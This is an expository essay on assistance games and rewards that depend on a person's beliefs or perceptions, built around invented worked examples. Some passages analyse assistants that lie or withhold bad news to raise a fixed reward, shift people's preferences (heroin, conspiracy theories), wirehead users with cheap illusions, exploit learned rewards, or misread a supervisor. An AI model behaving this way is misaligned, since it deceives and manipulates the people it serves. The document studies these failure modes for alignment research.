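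The test result is worth more to Anton when he can act on it. Suppose a treatment lowers his reward by 2 and cuts the loss from illness from 10 to 4. Without the result, he does best to skip the treatment, for an expected reward of −3 rather than −3.2. With the result, he takes the treatment only if he is ill, for an expected reward of 0.3 · (−6) = −1.8, so telling him is worth 1.2. As long as he chooses well, the result can't have negative value, because he could always act as if he hadn't heard it. A reward for being ill or well leaves out his dread, so it can count against telling him only if he would respond badly, for instance by giving up his job in a panic.

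### Payoffs that depend on what someone believes

Suppose Anton's payoff is −10 · b(ill)², where b(ill) is the probability he assigns to being ill. If he learns nothing, he gets −10 · 0.3² = −0.9. If the assistant tells him, he gets −10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of −3.0. A hint that moves his belief to 0.5 or 0.1 with equal chance gives an average of −1.3. The payoff curve bends downwards, so spreading out his possible beliefs lowers his average payoff.

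The desperate patient might have the payoff −10 · b(ill) · (1 − b(ill)), which is −2.1 while the patient doesn't know the result and 0 once they do, whatever the result is. The two patients face the same odds and the same physical future, but they want opposite things from the assistant.

Economists have modelled such payoffs for decades. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) lets a player's payoff depend on beliefs as well as actions, including beliefs about what other players believe, to capture emotions such as surprise and anger. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to people who feel hope or anxiety before they know the outcome. It also shows that these feelings can make a person's choices inconsistent over time.

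In AI planning, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-Dependent Rewards*. This model replaces a POMDP's state reward with a function ρ of the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains that an ordinary POMDP is the special case in which ρ is linear. The usual motive for belief-dependent rewards is exploration. For example, a robot that maps a building should reduce its uncertainty, but measures of uncertainty such as entropy can't be written as an expected state reward, as Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023) point out in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*.

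Anton's payoff is awkward for these methods. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a common technique that approximates a curved reward by a set of its tangent lines and uses the highest line at each belief. This works when the reward is for certainty, because that curve bends upwards. Anton's curve bends downwards and lies below all its tangents, so the highest one can greatly overestimate his payoff. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) avoids the restriction by searching through possible futures instead, and its listed uses include problems in which the planner should gather as little information as possible.

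In these planning models, however, the belief is the planner's own. An assistant that optimizes for Anton's payoff has to track Anton's belief, which may change with anything the assistant tells him.

### Adding what Anton has heard to the state

The standard reply is to add the person's past observations to the state, much as a modeller could add the image from the fridge camera. This is called state augmentation, and it lets the reward express many preferences that it otherwise could not. If the state records what Marta has seen, then "Marta has seen milk in the fridge" is a function of the state, so a preference about what she perceives fits the definition, regardless of how an assistant acts on it.

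In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for a single agent. In their construction, each state records everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals a score for the whole history. Any way of scoring complete histories can then be written as a reward on states, but the state grows with every step.

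For Anton, adding one variable to the state seems to be enough. The state records what the assistant has told him, and the reward is −10 if he has heard "you are ill", 0 if he has heard "you are well" and −0.9 if he has heard nothing. Telling him then gives −3.0 and silence gives −0.9, as before.

But −0.9 is the right figure for silence only if Anton learns nothing from the silence, and that depends on when the assistant is silent. The table compares the score under this fixed reward with the belief-based payoff Anton would get if he knew the assistant's policy.

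| Assistant's policy | Score under the fixed reward | Anton's payoff if he knows the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always report the result | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Never say anything | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Report good news half the time, never bad news | −0.59 | −1.38 |
| Report all good news, never bad news | −0.27 | −3.00 |
| Say "you are well" whatever the result | 0 | −0.90 |

An assistant that maximises the fixed reward lies to Anton. If it can't lie, it reports only good news, and if Anton knows this, he takes its silence to mean that he is ill.

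Adding more history doesn't help, because the payoff also depends on what the assistant would have said if the result had been bad, and no record of actual events contains that. Suppose Anton is healthy and hears "you are well". If the assistant always reports the result, those words justify a belief of 0, which gives a payoff of 0. If it says them to everybody, the justified belief stays at 0.3 and the payoff at −0.9. The state and the history are identical in the two cases. A person can't in general hold calibrated beliefs without knowing the assistant's policy, so a payoff based on the belief that the evidence warrants is not a fixed function of state and history.

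Psychological games allow this dependence. In equilibrium, the players' beliefs must match the strategies everyone uses, so payoffs and strategies are determined together. An assistance game instead fixes R before anyone chooses a policy. Geanakoplos and colleagues found that backward induction, which solved the game about paperclips and staples from its last move, no longer applies when payoffs aren't fixed in advance.

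### Adding Anton's brain to the state

A modeller could instead put Anton's actual belief into the state, as part of a description of his brain. The reward is then a fixed function again, since −10 times the square of a number in the state is a valid R(s). The difficulty is now in the transition function T, which has to specify how Anton's belief changes when he hears something. If T makes him believe whatever he hears, the assistant gets 0 by lying, and this time the score is accurate, because Anton really is at peace. If T makes him interpret the words in light of the assistant's policy, T depends on that policy, which the definition of the game doesn't allow.

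Including Anton's brain in the state also makes the human player's role unclear. If the brain in the state determines what Anton does, he has no choices to make, and the game becomes the single-agent problem with a fixed human policy. If he can choose independently of that brain, its contents may not match the beliefs he acts on. He could put his affairs in order as if he knew he was dying while the variable is still 0.3. The assistant also shouldn't be able to observe the whole brain, because Anton's preferences are presumably in it too, and an assistant that could read them would know θ and have nothing to learn.

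Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, built a working model of the first kind, with a fixed human policy. A simulated user walks through a maze, sees an object in a side room, and has to remember it to pick the matching end of a corridor. At every step, each remembered sighting may fade, with a probability that differs between users. The user forms a belief from the memories that remain and acts sensibly on it. The assistant sees the maze and the user's moves, but has to infer the user's current memory and rate of forgetting, which are also part of its state.

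In simulation, watching a user's moves for 45 steps cut the error in the estimated rate of forgetting by 90 percent. The trained assistant mostly left users with good memories alone, gave forgetful ones more reminders and advice, and relied more on direct advice for those who forgot almost everything. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the assistant knows how the maze works and what kind of forgetting to expect, and they did not test it with real people.

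The reward in this model is the task reward, which depends on the maze and the user's action, minus a penalty for interrupting. The state includes the user's memory, but the reward does not depend on it. The assistant gets the same reward whether the user reaches the right end by a lucky guess or just as fast in full confidence, and the user's distress at forgetting does not lower it. So even when the state includes beliefs, the modeller still has to decide whether the reward should depend on them.

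Adding a term for the user's peace of mind would be easy, but the simulated user always trusts a reminder. Zhu and colleagues let the assistant repeat only things the user saw. If the assistant could invent reminders, a reward for peace of mind would create the same incentive as Anton's fixed reward in the last row of the table.

Carroll and colleagues anticipate this problem, noting that anyone who models beliefs as part of the state will probably want an objective that an assistant can't increase by making those beliefs worse. One option they mention is to evaluate everything as the person would under correct beliefs. For Anton, if "correct" means knowing the truth, b(ill) is 1 when he is ill and 0 when he is well. His payoff then averages −3 whatever the assistant says, so the assistant no longer has a reason to lie to him, but it also has no reason to respect his wish not to know.

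### A person who comes to want the drug

Suppose the assistant tells Anton after all, and a year later he is glad that it did. CIRL can't represent this change of mind, because θ never changes during a game.

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a harsher case, in which an assistant forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more. CIRL usually assumes that the human knows the true reward and acts on it more or less rationally. Armstrong calls this kind of assumption, which connects what people do to what they want, a bridging law. Under this bridging law, the request is evidence that the person likes heroin. Since heroin is also easy to supply, Armstrong concludes that drugging people is then the optimal policy.

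Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, replied that this can't rig the evidence in a CIRL game. There is a true reward function from the start, and an optimal assistant updates its belief about it by Bayes' rule. The assistant therefore can't expect its own action to raise the probability that the person likes heroin, because of the same averaging property that made telling Anton worthless.

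For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the person wants heroin. If it knows that anybody who has been given heroin asks for more, the request is equally likely whether or not the person wants heroin, so the probability stays at 5 percent. If it thinks that only people who want heroin would ask, it expects a request with a probability of 5 percent, so its average belief afterwards is still 5 percent. The assistant sees no way to make the person easier to please in either case.

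Shah conceded that the second assistant could still do harm by mistake if it had a bad model of people. It might give someone a dose of heroin to find out whether they like it, see them ask for more, and wrongly conclude that they do. Shah also pointed out that a person can't go from not wanting heroin to wanting it within one episode of the game. If this happens in reality, the assistant's policy is no longer optimal, and what it does depends on how the policy carries over to a situation outside its model.

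Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward function rules out less than it seems to. Suppose the assistant knows that people refuse heroin if it asks them first, and want more if it forces the drug on them first. Since it assumes that they act on one unchanging reward, it needs a single function that explains both facts. One such function rewards no heroin for people it has asked and heroin for people it has forced. With that function, θ never changes and the assistant updates correctly, but it may still do best by forcing the drug on people without asking.

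Armstrong and Shah disagree less than their exchange suggests. Armstrong accepts that an assistant can't rig its learning about something that is truly beyond its influence. Shah accepts that the choice of prior and updating rule can go badly wrong, and that assistance games don't come close to dealing with people who acquire new preferences. In Armstrong's milder example, someone who feels sick at the sight of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and a friend who talked them into trying them would have done nothing wrong. The problem is hard to fix because the description has the same structure if heroin replaces strawberries.

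### Which version of the person is the judge?

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that θ is fixed. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process, the transition function is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the assistant's action can change θ as well as the state. They interpret θ broadly as the person's cognitive state, including any beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things.

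In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The original Bob values each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. If the exposure stops, he returns to his original view. The total value over three steps depends on which Bob's values are used.

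| Whose judgement counts | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Evaluating everything by the starting θ is the closest match to CIRL, and here it gives the answer most people would want. Carroll and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition at the start is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Because the assistant serves that original ambition, it pushes him into poetry, which he then hates, and keeps encouraging him for as long as the model runs.

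They compare eight rules for choosing the judge, and each one either encourages influence that looks objectionable or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every version of the person that could arise would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, so in Bob's case the assistant does nothing.

We can't tell which rule is right from the states, actions and rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a personal trainer app that can nudge Diana to get off the sofa. She doesn't want the nudges when she is tired, but is glad of them once she is exercising. Their example has exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. This is the same problem as Armstrong's strawberries and heroin, but here we can check that the mathematics is identical. These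 toy examples assume that the designer already knows how people's judgements change. They prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

A modeller can use state augmentation here too, putting θ into the state and writing one reward function for the combination. Carroll and colleagues reply that the most natural reading of such a function scores each step by the current θ. This is the rule in the first row of the table, under which turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases the reward. Any of the other rules can also be written as a reward on states once the states include the history, but the modeller has to choose the rule first.

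### Preferences that change between rounds

In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, θ may be different in every round, and the assistant sees the reward after each round, which a CIRL assistant does not. The average reward of the paper's algorithms eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

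This game also uses the current θ to evaluate each round, as in the first row of Bob's table. But it fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to change the person's preferences. Anton could want silence in one round and the truth in the next, as long as nothing the assistant told him caused the change. The model doesn't cover the heroin case or Bob's conversion.

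The paper also analyzes the case without this restriction. Suppose a game has three possible preferences, the human can send only two signals, and the players score a point whenever the assistant guesses the preference. For any sequence of preferences, some fixed code chosen in hindsight would have scored in at least two-thirds of the rounds, by giving each of the two most common preferences its own signal. Now suppose an opponent picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Because the human and the assistant choose their policies separately, there is always a preference that the assistant guesses correctly with probability at most one half, and the opponent picks that one. On average, the players' score falls short of the best fixed code's by at least one-sixth of the rounds, however long they play.

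This opponent is trying to make them fail, but a person whose tastes shift in response to help is not. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to the assistant. It doesn't establish how well an assistant could do if those responses followed a pattern it could learn.

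## A garden or a picture of one: assisting someone who cares about what they perceive

Ingrid is renovating a house in which every room has a window overlooking its own plot. She chooses what to put on the first plot, and an assistant that has watched her chooses for the next. This example and its numbers are invented. Each plot can have a garden outside the window, a cheaper garden behind a wall where she can't see it from the house, a painted screen that looks like a garden from indoors, or nothing. If Ingrid's preference is world-based, she gains 10 when a garden exists. If it is perception-based, she gains 10 when she sees one, whether real or painted. She always knows which option is in place, so for now the example involves no deception.

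| Option | Cost | Total if world-based | Total if perception-based | Total if she doesn't care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garden outside the window (real and seen) | 6 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Garden behind the wall (real, unseen) | 3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Painted screen (seen only) | 1 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A reward parameter that leaves out seeing

Suppose the designer gave the assistant only two possible values of θ, "cares about gardens" and "does not care", and defined caring as gaining 10 when a garden exists. Ingrid actually cares about what she perceives, so she puts up the screen.

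The assistant assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, with each value multiplied by a factor β that is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. With β = 1, its two hypotheses give her choice these probabilities:

P(screen | cares) = e⁻¹ / (e⁴ + e⁷ + e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.0003

P(screen | does not care) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³ + e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.26

The second probability is about 810 times the first. An assistant that started at even odds is now 99.9 percent sure that Ingrid doesn't care about gardens, so it leaves the next plot empty. She gets 0, when a second screen would have given her 9. Even if the assistant had started out 99 percent sure that she cared, the same purchase would have lowered that to 11 percent, and it would still have left the plot empty.

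More evidence makes the error worse. After a second screen, the odds against her caring are over 650,000 to 1, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and neither describes Ingrid. Even under the better hypothesis, three screens in a row have a probability of less than 2 percent. That is a warning sign, but the assistant would need a separate check to notice it.

Assuming that Ingrid makes more mistakes doesn't help either. With β = 0.1, the screen is only weak evidence, and the assistant still gives a 37 percent chance that she cares. That is enough for it to build the garden behind the wall, and she ends up with −3. The same thing happens if she tells it that she wants gardens. The assistant is then certain of the first hypothesis and picks the best option under it, a garden she can't see.

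In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes the general problem that a person may attach rewards to states they track in their own mind, which may differ from the states in the assistant's model. The assistant then has to learn both what those states are and how much the person values them.

### Adding a variable for what is in view

State augmentation repairs the example. The designer adds a variable to the state for whether Ingrid can see a garden, and a third value of θ under which she gains 10 when she can. To keep the sums short, suppose the assistant already knows that she cares about gardens in one way or the other, and let p be its probability that she is perception-based. The expected totals are:

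- garden outside the window: 4
- garden behind the wall: 7(1 − p) − 3p = 7 − 10p
- painted screen: 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

The garden behind the wall is best when p is below 0.3, the visible garden is best between 0.3 and 0.5, and the screen is best above 0.5. The assistant chooses the visible garden in the middle range because it is the second-best option for both kinds of person.

The assistant can now learn from what Ingrid did. A perception-based person has a 99 percent chance of putting up the screen, so a single purchase, the same one that misled the first assistant, raises p from 0.01 to 0.97.

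If the assistant hasn't seen her choose, it can ask. At p = 0.4, its best option without asking is the visible garden, worth 4. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it builds the walled garden with probability 0.6 and puts up the screen with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.6 · 7 + 0.4 · 9 = 7.8. Asking is therefore worth up to 3.8, more than the walled garden costs. Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, whose story could have ended well if the genie had asked whether he meant food as well.

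An assistant that is nearly sure has much less reason to ask. At p = 0.01, the answer is worth only 0.12, so if the annoyance of being asked would outweigh that for Ingrid, the assistant builds behind the wall without asking. In one of every hundred such cases, the person is perception-based and loses 3 on a garden they can't see.

A person can also care about both things. Suppose Ingrid gains 6 when a garden exists and another 4 when she sees one. Her totals are then 4 for the visible garden and 3 each for the walled garden and the screen, the same as the averages the assistant calculated at p = 0.4. Without asking, the assistant would treat her the same as someone whose type it doesn't know. But asking her would gain nothing, because the visible garden is her best option.

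### Cheaper screens and better ones

If Ingrid's reward depends on what she sees, the best policy is the one that makes her see a garden with the smallest penalty. The definition of the game does not rank paint below plants. If a headset produces the same view with a penalty of 0.1, the assistant switches to the headset, and the threshold for choosing it over the visible garden falls from p = 0.5 to p = 0.41.

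The threshold can't fall below 0.4 as long as a view is worth 10. But a headset could also show a better garden than any that would grow on the plot. Suppose a perception-based person would value that view at 100, and it costs 1. The headset then beats the garden behind the wall when 100p − 1 exceeds 7 − 10p, which happens once p passes about 0.07. An assistant that is 90 percent sure Ingrid wants real plants would still give her the headset, because a 10 percent chance of a reward of 100 outweighs the likelier but much smaller reward from the real garden.

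If Ingrid's reward is world-based, giving her the view of a garden without the garden would be wireheading the human rather than the assistant. Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that assistance games avoid wireheading because a reward signal in them only provides information about the actual reward, so an assistant that takes over the signal gains nothing and loses information. This argument works for the assistant's own signal, and also for Ingrid's view if the view is only her evidence that there is a garden. But if she wants the view itself, then the view is the actual reward, and the assistant helps her by producing it.

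So whether the headset wireheads Ingrid or helps her depends on θ, which the assistant doesn't know. Only the prior over θ and what the assistant has learned since keep a world-based person out of the headset; the framework itself doesn't favor either outcome. Everitt and colleagues, who mention virtual reality as a way for people to fool their own reward functions, warn that an agent's inferences about the intended reward are highly sensitive to its prior and its likelihood function. Since the agent never observes the true rewards, it can't learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. In Ingrid's case the designer also has to supply a scale for the rewards, because the assistant's choice depends on both how likely she is to be perception-based and how much she could gain if she is.

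Setting p to zero would rule out the headset completely. It would also give us the same assistant as the first one, which inferred from her buying a screen that she didn't like gardens.

### Gardens as a means to a view, and views as a means to a garden

A perception-based Ingrid might still plant a real garden if nobody sold screens, but only as a means to the view, while a world-based Ingrid might look out of the window every morning only to check that the plants are alive. Philosophers call something a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal and something they want for what it leads to an instrumental goal. To tell the two Ingrids apart, the assistant has to work out whether the garden or the view is her terminal goal.

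*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a similar case. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she is eating them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In an example of Russell's, the instrumental goal also rests on a mistake. Harriet asks for coffee because she needs perking up and wrongly believes that the petrol station sells it. She might be just as happy with tea or a cola.

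A common method of reward learning systematically gets such cases wrong. It shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and assumes that they choose the clip with more reward within it. But people also consider what they expect to happen next. Suppose two clips each show one step from the same starting point. Someone who looks ahead chooses the one that ends in the more promising state, and the method assigns a high reward to that state itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it reflects only how much reward a person can expect from each state onwards.

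They show how much damage this can do in a world with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. The instrumental goal comes next and gives a reward of −1 per step. The terminal goal follows and gives a large reward M once, before the agent returns to the common state. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal for any number of steps.

For example, suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and earns a reward of 19, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the instrumental goal is 1 instead of −1, an error of a tenth of M. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

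Marklund and colleagues prove two results about this example. If the learned reward includes at least a fixed share of the value function, however small, an agent that maximises it will do as badly as possible when M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. If the learned reward is the value function itself, as in their result on comparisons, this happens for any M above about 1.01 with the numbers used here.

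Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two conditions. High-reward states are hard to revisit, and some promising but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. Both conditions hold in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing. Human therapists ask patients to hold off washing for a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned from their transcripts might reward the short abstentions and keep producing them, since a cured patient would stop coming. The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state world, and they say real learned rewards probably won't fit their exact definition of mixing.

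Ingrid's house can meet the same conditions. Suppose she is world-based, and the assistant has wrongly learned from her mornings at the window that each new view is worth 1.5 to her. This error is harmless in a single decision, because the assistant still ranks the garden behind the wall highest. But the plot has room for only one garden, and the assistant can put up a new screen every day for 1. Each screen appears to earn 0.5, so the assistant keeps adding them, and after a year Ingrid has lost 365.

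Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a remedy. They assume that a person scores a clip by the rewards in it plus an estimate of what will follow from its last state:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The assistant fits both functions, r and V, to the person's choices. If someone keeps choosing chess clips in which the opponent loses the queen, the fitted V is high for those positions, while r rewards only winning.

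V can also reflect false beliefs. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right. An earlier method, which assumes that people's beliefs are correct, infers that the person likes the left-hand side. In the new model, the left-hand side merely has a high V. Marklund and Van Roy prove, under two axioms, that whenever r and V together describe a person's choices between clips, r alone correctly ranks whole futures. The person's beliefs needn't be accurate, but the proof assumes that they expect the effects of the early steps to fade in the long run. In simulations, the method recovered the reward from choices based on mistaken beliefs.

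For Ingrid this would help in principle. If she chooses a view even when she knows nothing follows from it, the credit belongs in r. But both functions take the state as their input, so if the state has no variable for what she can see, neither can represent her interest in the view. Marklund and colleagues also suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in the three-state world a small remaining error is enough to cause misalignment.

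### What should the assistant assume before it has met her?

Russell's account of preference can be read in two ways. He asks us to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life in enough detail to be a virtual experience, and saying which we prefer. If the films show only what Ingrid would see from indoors, a garden and a perfect screen look the same, and she will seem to care only about what she perceives, whatever she really wants. If they also show the plots from above, she can tell the garden from the screen. The second reading fits Russell better, because he says that preferences cover everything a person might care about. He also says that a preference which could affect no actual or hypothetical choice is probably meaningless. Ingrid's preference passes that test, because a choice between the walled garden and the screen would reveal it.

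Russell insists that human preferences go far beyond pleasure, and that people care about how others fare. Some economists reply that people give to others for the warm glow. Russell says that robots should be aware of this possibility, though his book assumes that people do care. An assistant would need to know which kind of donor it was helping, because a forged letter of thanks would satisfy someone who gives for the glow but not someone who wants the money to arrive. The book also allows that experience itself matters. For example, a robot might keep itself in good repair partly because the sight of a damaged one could upset people passing by.

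The best-known argument for a low p comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He describes a machine that would give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank, believing it all to be real. Nozick thought that we wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not merely feel as if we did. A 1989 version adds that few of us would wish our children a happy life built on deceptions they never detected, with friends who only pretend to admire their work and a partner who is secretly unfaithful. Nozick writes that a person who takes pleasure in things like admiration and fidelity "wants them to be so".

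The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports several later studies that put the question to people, including those by Weijers, by Hindriks and Douven, and by De Brigard. In the last two columns below, everyone who didn't choose reality counts as perception-based, and their share is p for Ingrid's next plot.

| Study | Question | Chose reality | p | Best option for Ingrid |
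| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers | Would you plug in? | 84% | 0.16 | Garden behind the wall |
| Hindriks and Douven | Would you plug in? (short version) | 71% | 0.29 | Garden behind the wall |
| Hindriks and Douven | Would you take a pill with the same effect on pleasure? | 47% | 0.53 | Painted screen |
| Weijers | What should a stranger choose who has spent half their life in the machine? | 45% | 0.55 | Painted screen |
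| De Brigard | You are already in the machine. Would you leave? | 13% | 0.87 | Painted screen |

This is a crude way to set a prior, since a question about the rest of your life is a poor guide to what you want outside the window. Still, changing the wording moves p across both thresholds in the example. The usual explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible influence. The 13 percent figure deserves the least weight because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study was small and gave few details of how it was run. The pill is a different case because it changes how people feel but not what they perceive.

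A study by Rowland comes closer to testing whether people care about reality at all. It asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90 percent picked the one in touch with reality. The survey didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which inflates the figure by an unknown amount. Together, the results suggest to me that most people give some weight to reality and will trade it for enough pleasure, more than they suggest a population of two types.

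Philosophers use the experience machine to test theories of well-being, so they treat some answers as noise when an assistant should count them as evidence. Some people told Weijers that they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others. Their answer is little help in deciding whether reality is good *for them*. But the reward in an assistance game covers everything a person cares about, and wanting one's family to be looked after is clearly a preference about the world. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and those answers are noise for both the philosopher and the assistant.

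If answers shift this much with the wording, asking Ingrid is also less useful than it seemed. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, whichever type she is. At p = 0.4, the assistant's expected total after asking falls from 7.8 to 5.9, so asking adds 1.9 instead of 3.8. Timing matters too, because if the assistant installed the headset before asking, Ingrid would probably say she wanted to keep it. What people do once they are connected may be even weaker evidence of what they care about. Russell describes experiments in which people with electrodes in the brain stimulated themselves thousands of times and neglected food and hygiene.

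### Leaving experience out of the reward, or putting some in

The example's numbers seem to count against a reward that depends only on the world outside Ingrid's head. Giving her the walled garden when her reward depends on what she perceives leaves her 12 worse off than her best option, compared with 8 for giving her the screen when her reward depends on the world.

The best argument for leaving experience out of the reward is that people can notice and correct the mistakes this causes, but may never notice the mistakes caused by including it. Suppose the screen is now so convincing that Ingrid takes it for a garden. If she wanted a view and got a wall, she will see the wall as soon as she looks out, and complain. If she wanted plants and got paint, she won't know to complain, and the assistant will repeat the mistake on every plot. By the second plot, she will have lost 16. Leaving experience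 out also gives the assistant no reason to supply a headset instead of a garden, however cheap or dazzling the headset is.

I find this a persuasive reason to set p low, but not to set it to zero. The complaint is useful only if the assistant has a hypothesis that explains it. The assistant at the start of this example had no such hypothesis, and it mistook her interest in screens for indifference.

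Pain is the strongest argument for a mixed reward. An anaesthetic changes what the patient feels but not the surgeon's cut. A reward that ignored experience would give the anaesthetic no value beyond its effects on the operation and recovery. People also buy landscape paintings knowing that they aren't real landscapes. Even Nozick accepted that the experience machine's pleasures might be fine in limited doses.

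The reward need not be the sum of the two parts. Nozick thinks we value a connection with reality, which suggests a reward of 10 only if the garden is real and Ingrid sees it. The visible garden is then worth 4, the walled garden −3 and the screen −1. This reward is still a function of the augmented state, and the assistant can't exploit it with a better headset, because the experience counts for nothing without the plants. But it also gives no credit for the anaesthetic or the painting, and an assistant maximizing it would overrule Ingrid if she knowingly preferred the screen. Nozick would accept that, because he argued that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. An assistance game can include a value of that kind only if the designer builds it into the set of possible rewards, and the assistant then serves the designer's view of a good life along with Ingrid's.

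Measuring the reward system in people's brains would probably not settle the weights. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, gives reasons for pessimism about using human reward functions as a target for AI. One is that the standard theory of reinforcement learning treats reward as an input from outside the agent, while an animal has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. Aiming at those signals would also come close to assuming that everyone is perception-based.

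A designer who includes experience therefore has to choose its weight, and should probably also set a ceiling on it. If no view can count for more than 10, p must be above 0.4 before the assistant picks even a free headset over the visible garden, whereas 0.07 was enough without a ceiling.

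## A misread supervisor and a house with hidden flaws: when the evidence about reward is corrupted

Ingrid's assistant has to infer from her actions whether she wants a garden or only a view. It may misperceive an action, or perceive it correctly and misunderstand why she took it. Russell argues that an assistant has no motive to take over its reward signal because it gains nothing by doing so, but evidence can be false even when no one wants it to be.

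*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a disagreement among researchers soon after CIRL appeared. Some held that a CIRL assistant is safe because it treats its sensory data only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. Others held that it is as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because a human action is one more signal that depends on the reward function.

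### A cellar where the assistant misreads its supervisor

Everitt and colleagues built an example with two states, which can be pictured as a study and a cellar. The assistant can go to either room and stay there, or wait and let the supervisor choose a room by making the gesture for it. The gestures don't always work, and the assistant doesn't know how reliable they are. In the study, the supervisor's gesture doesn't affect whether they move to the cellar. In the cellar, the light is so bad that the assistant sees the gesture for the cellar whichever one the supervisor makes.

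Suppose the supervisor prefers the study. Each time the assistant waits in the cellar, the supervisor gestures for the study, but the assistant sees the gesture for the cellar. Half the time, they end up in the study. There are two possible explanations for this pattern.

| Explanation | Preferred room | Gesture the supervisor makes | Why they reach the study half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
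| The assistant misreads the gesture | Study | Study | The gesture for the study works only half the time |
| The assistant sees correctly | Cellar | Cellar | The gesture for the cellar fails half the time |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. An assistant that starts 90 percent sure that it sees correctly is still 90 percent sure after a thousand attempts. If the preferred room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, the assistant expects 0.9 per step in the cellar and 0.1 in the study. It goes to the cellar, stays there and earns 0 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

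The fault is in the observation channel, not the state-based reward, which gives the assistant nothing for misreading the gesture. CIRL's definition assumes that the assistant sees each human action correctly, and in the cellar it doesn't. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a highly intelligent CIRL assistant may be prone to wireheading its own signal, because it may find a state where all the evidence suggests a high reward. They add that this requires a much more elaborate set-up than it would for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL may be less vulnerable.

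In online discussion of an early version, one reader objected that the assistant can move from the study to the cellar but the supervisor can't. The reply was that chance could take them there instead. The example needs only an assistant that can stay in the cellar, and a supervisor whose actions in the study reveal nothing about which room is better. Another reader would have preferred an example in which the supervisor acts against their own preferences in the cellar, perhaps because of drugs or propaganda. The mathematics would be much the same, but the fault would be in the assistant's model of the human.

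### How often the evidence can be wrong

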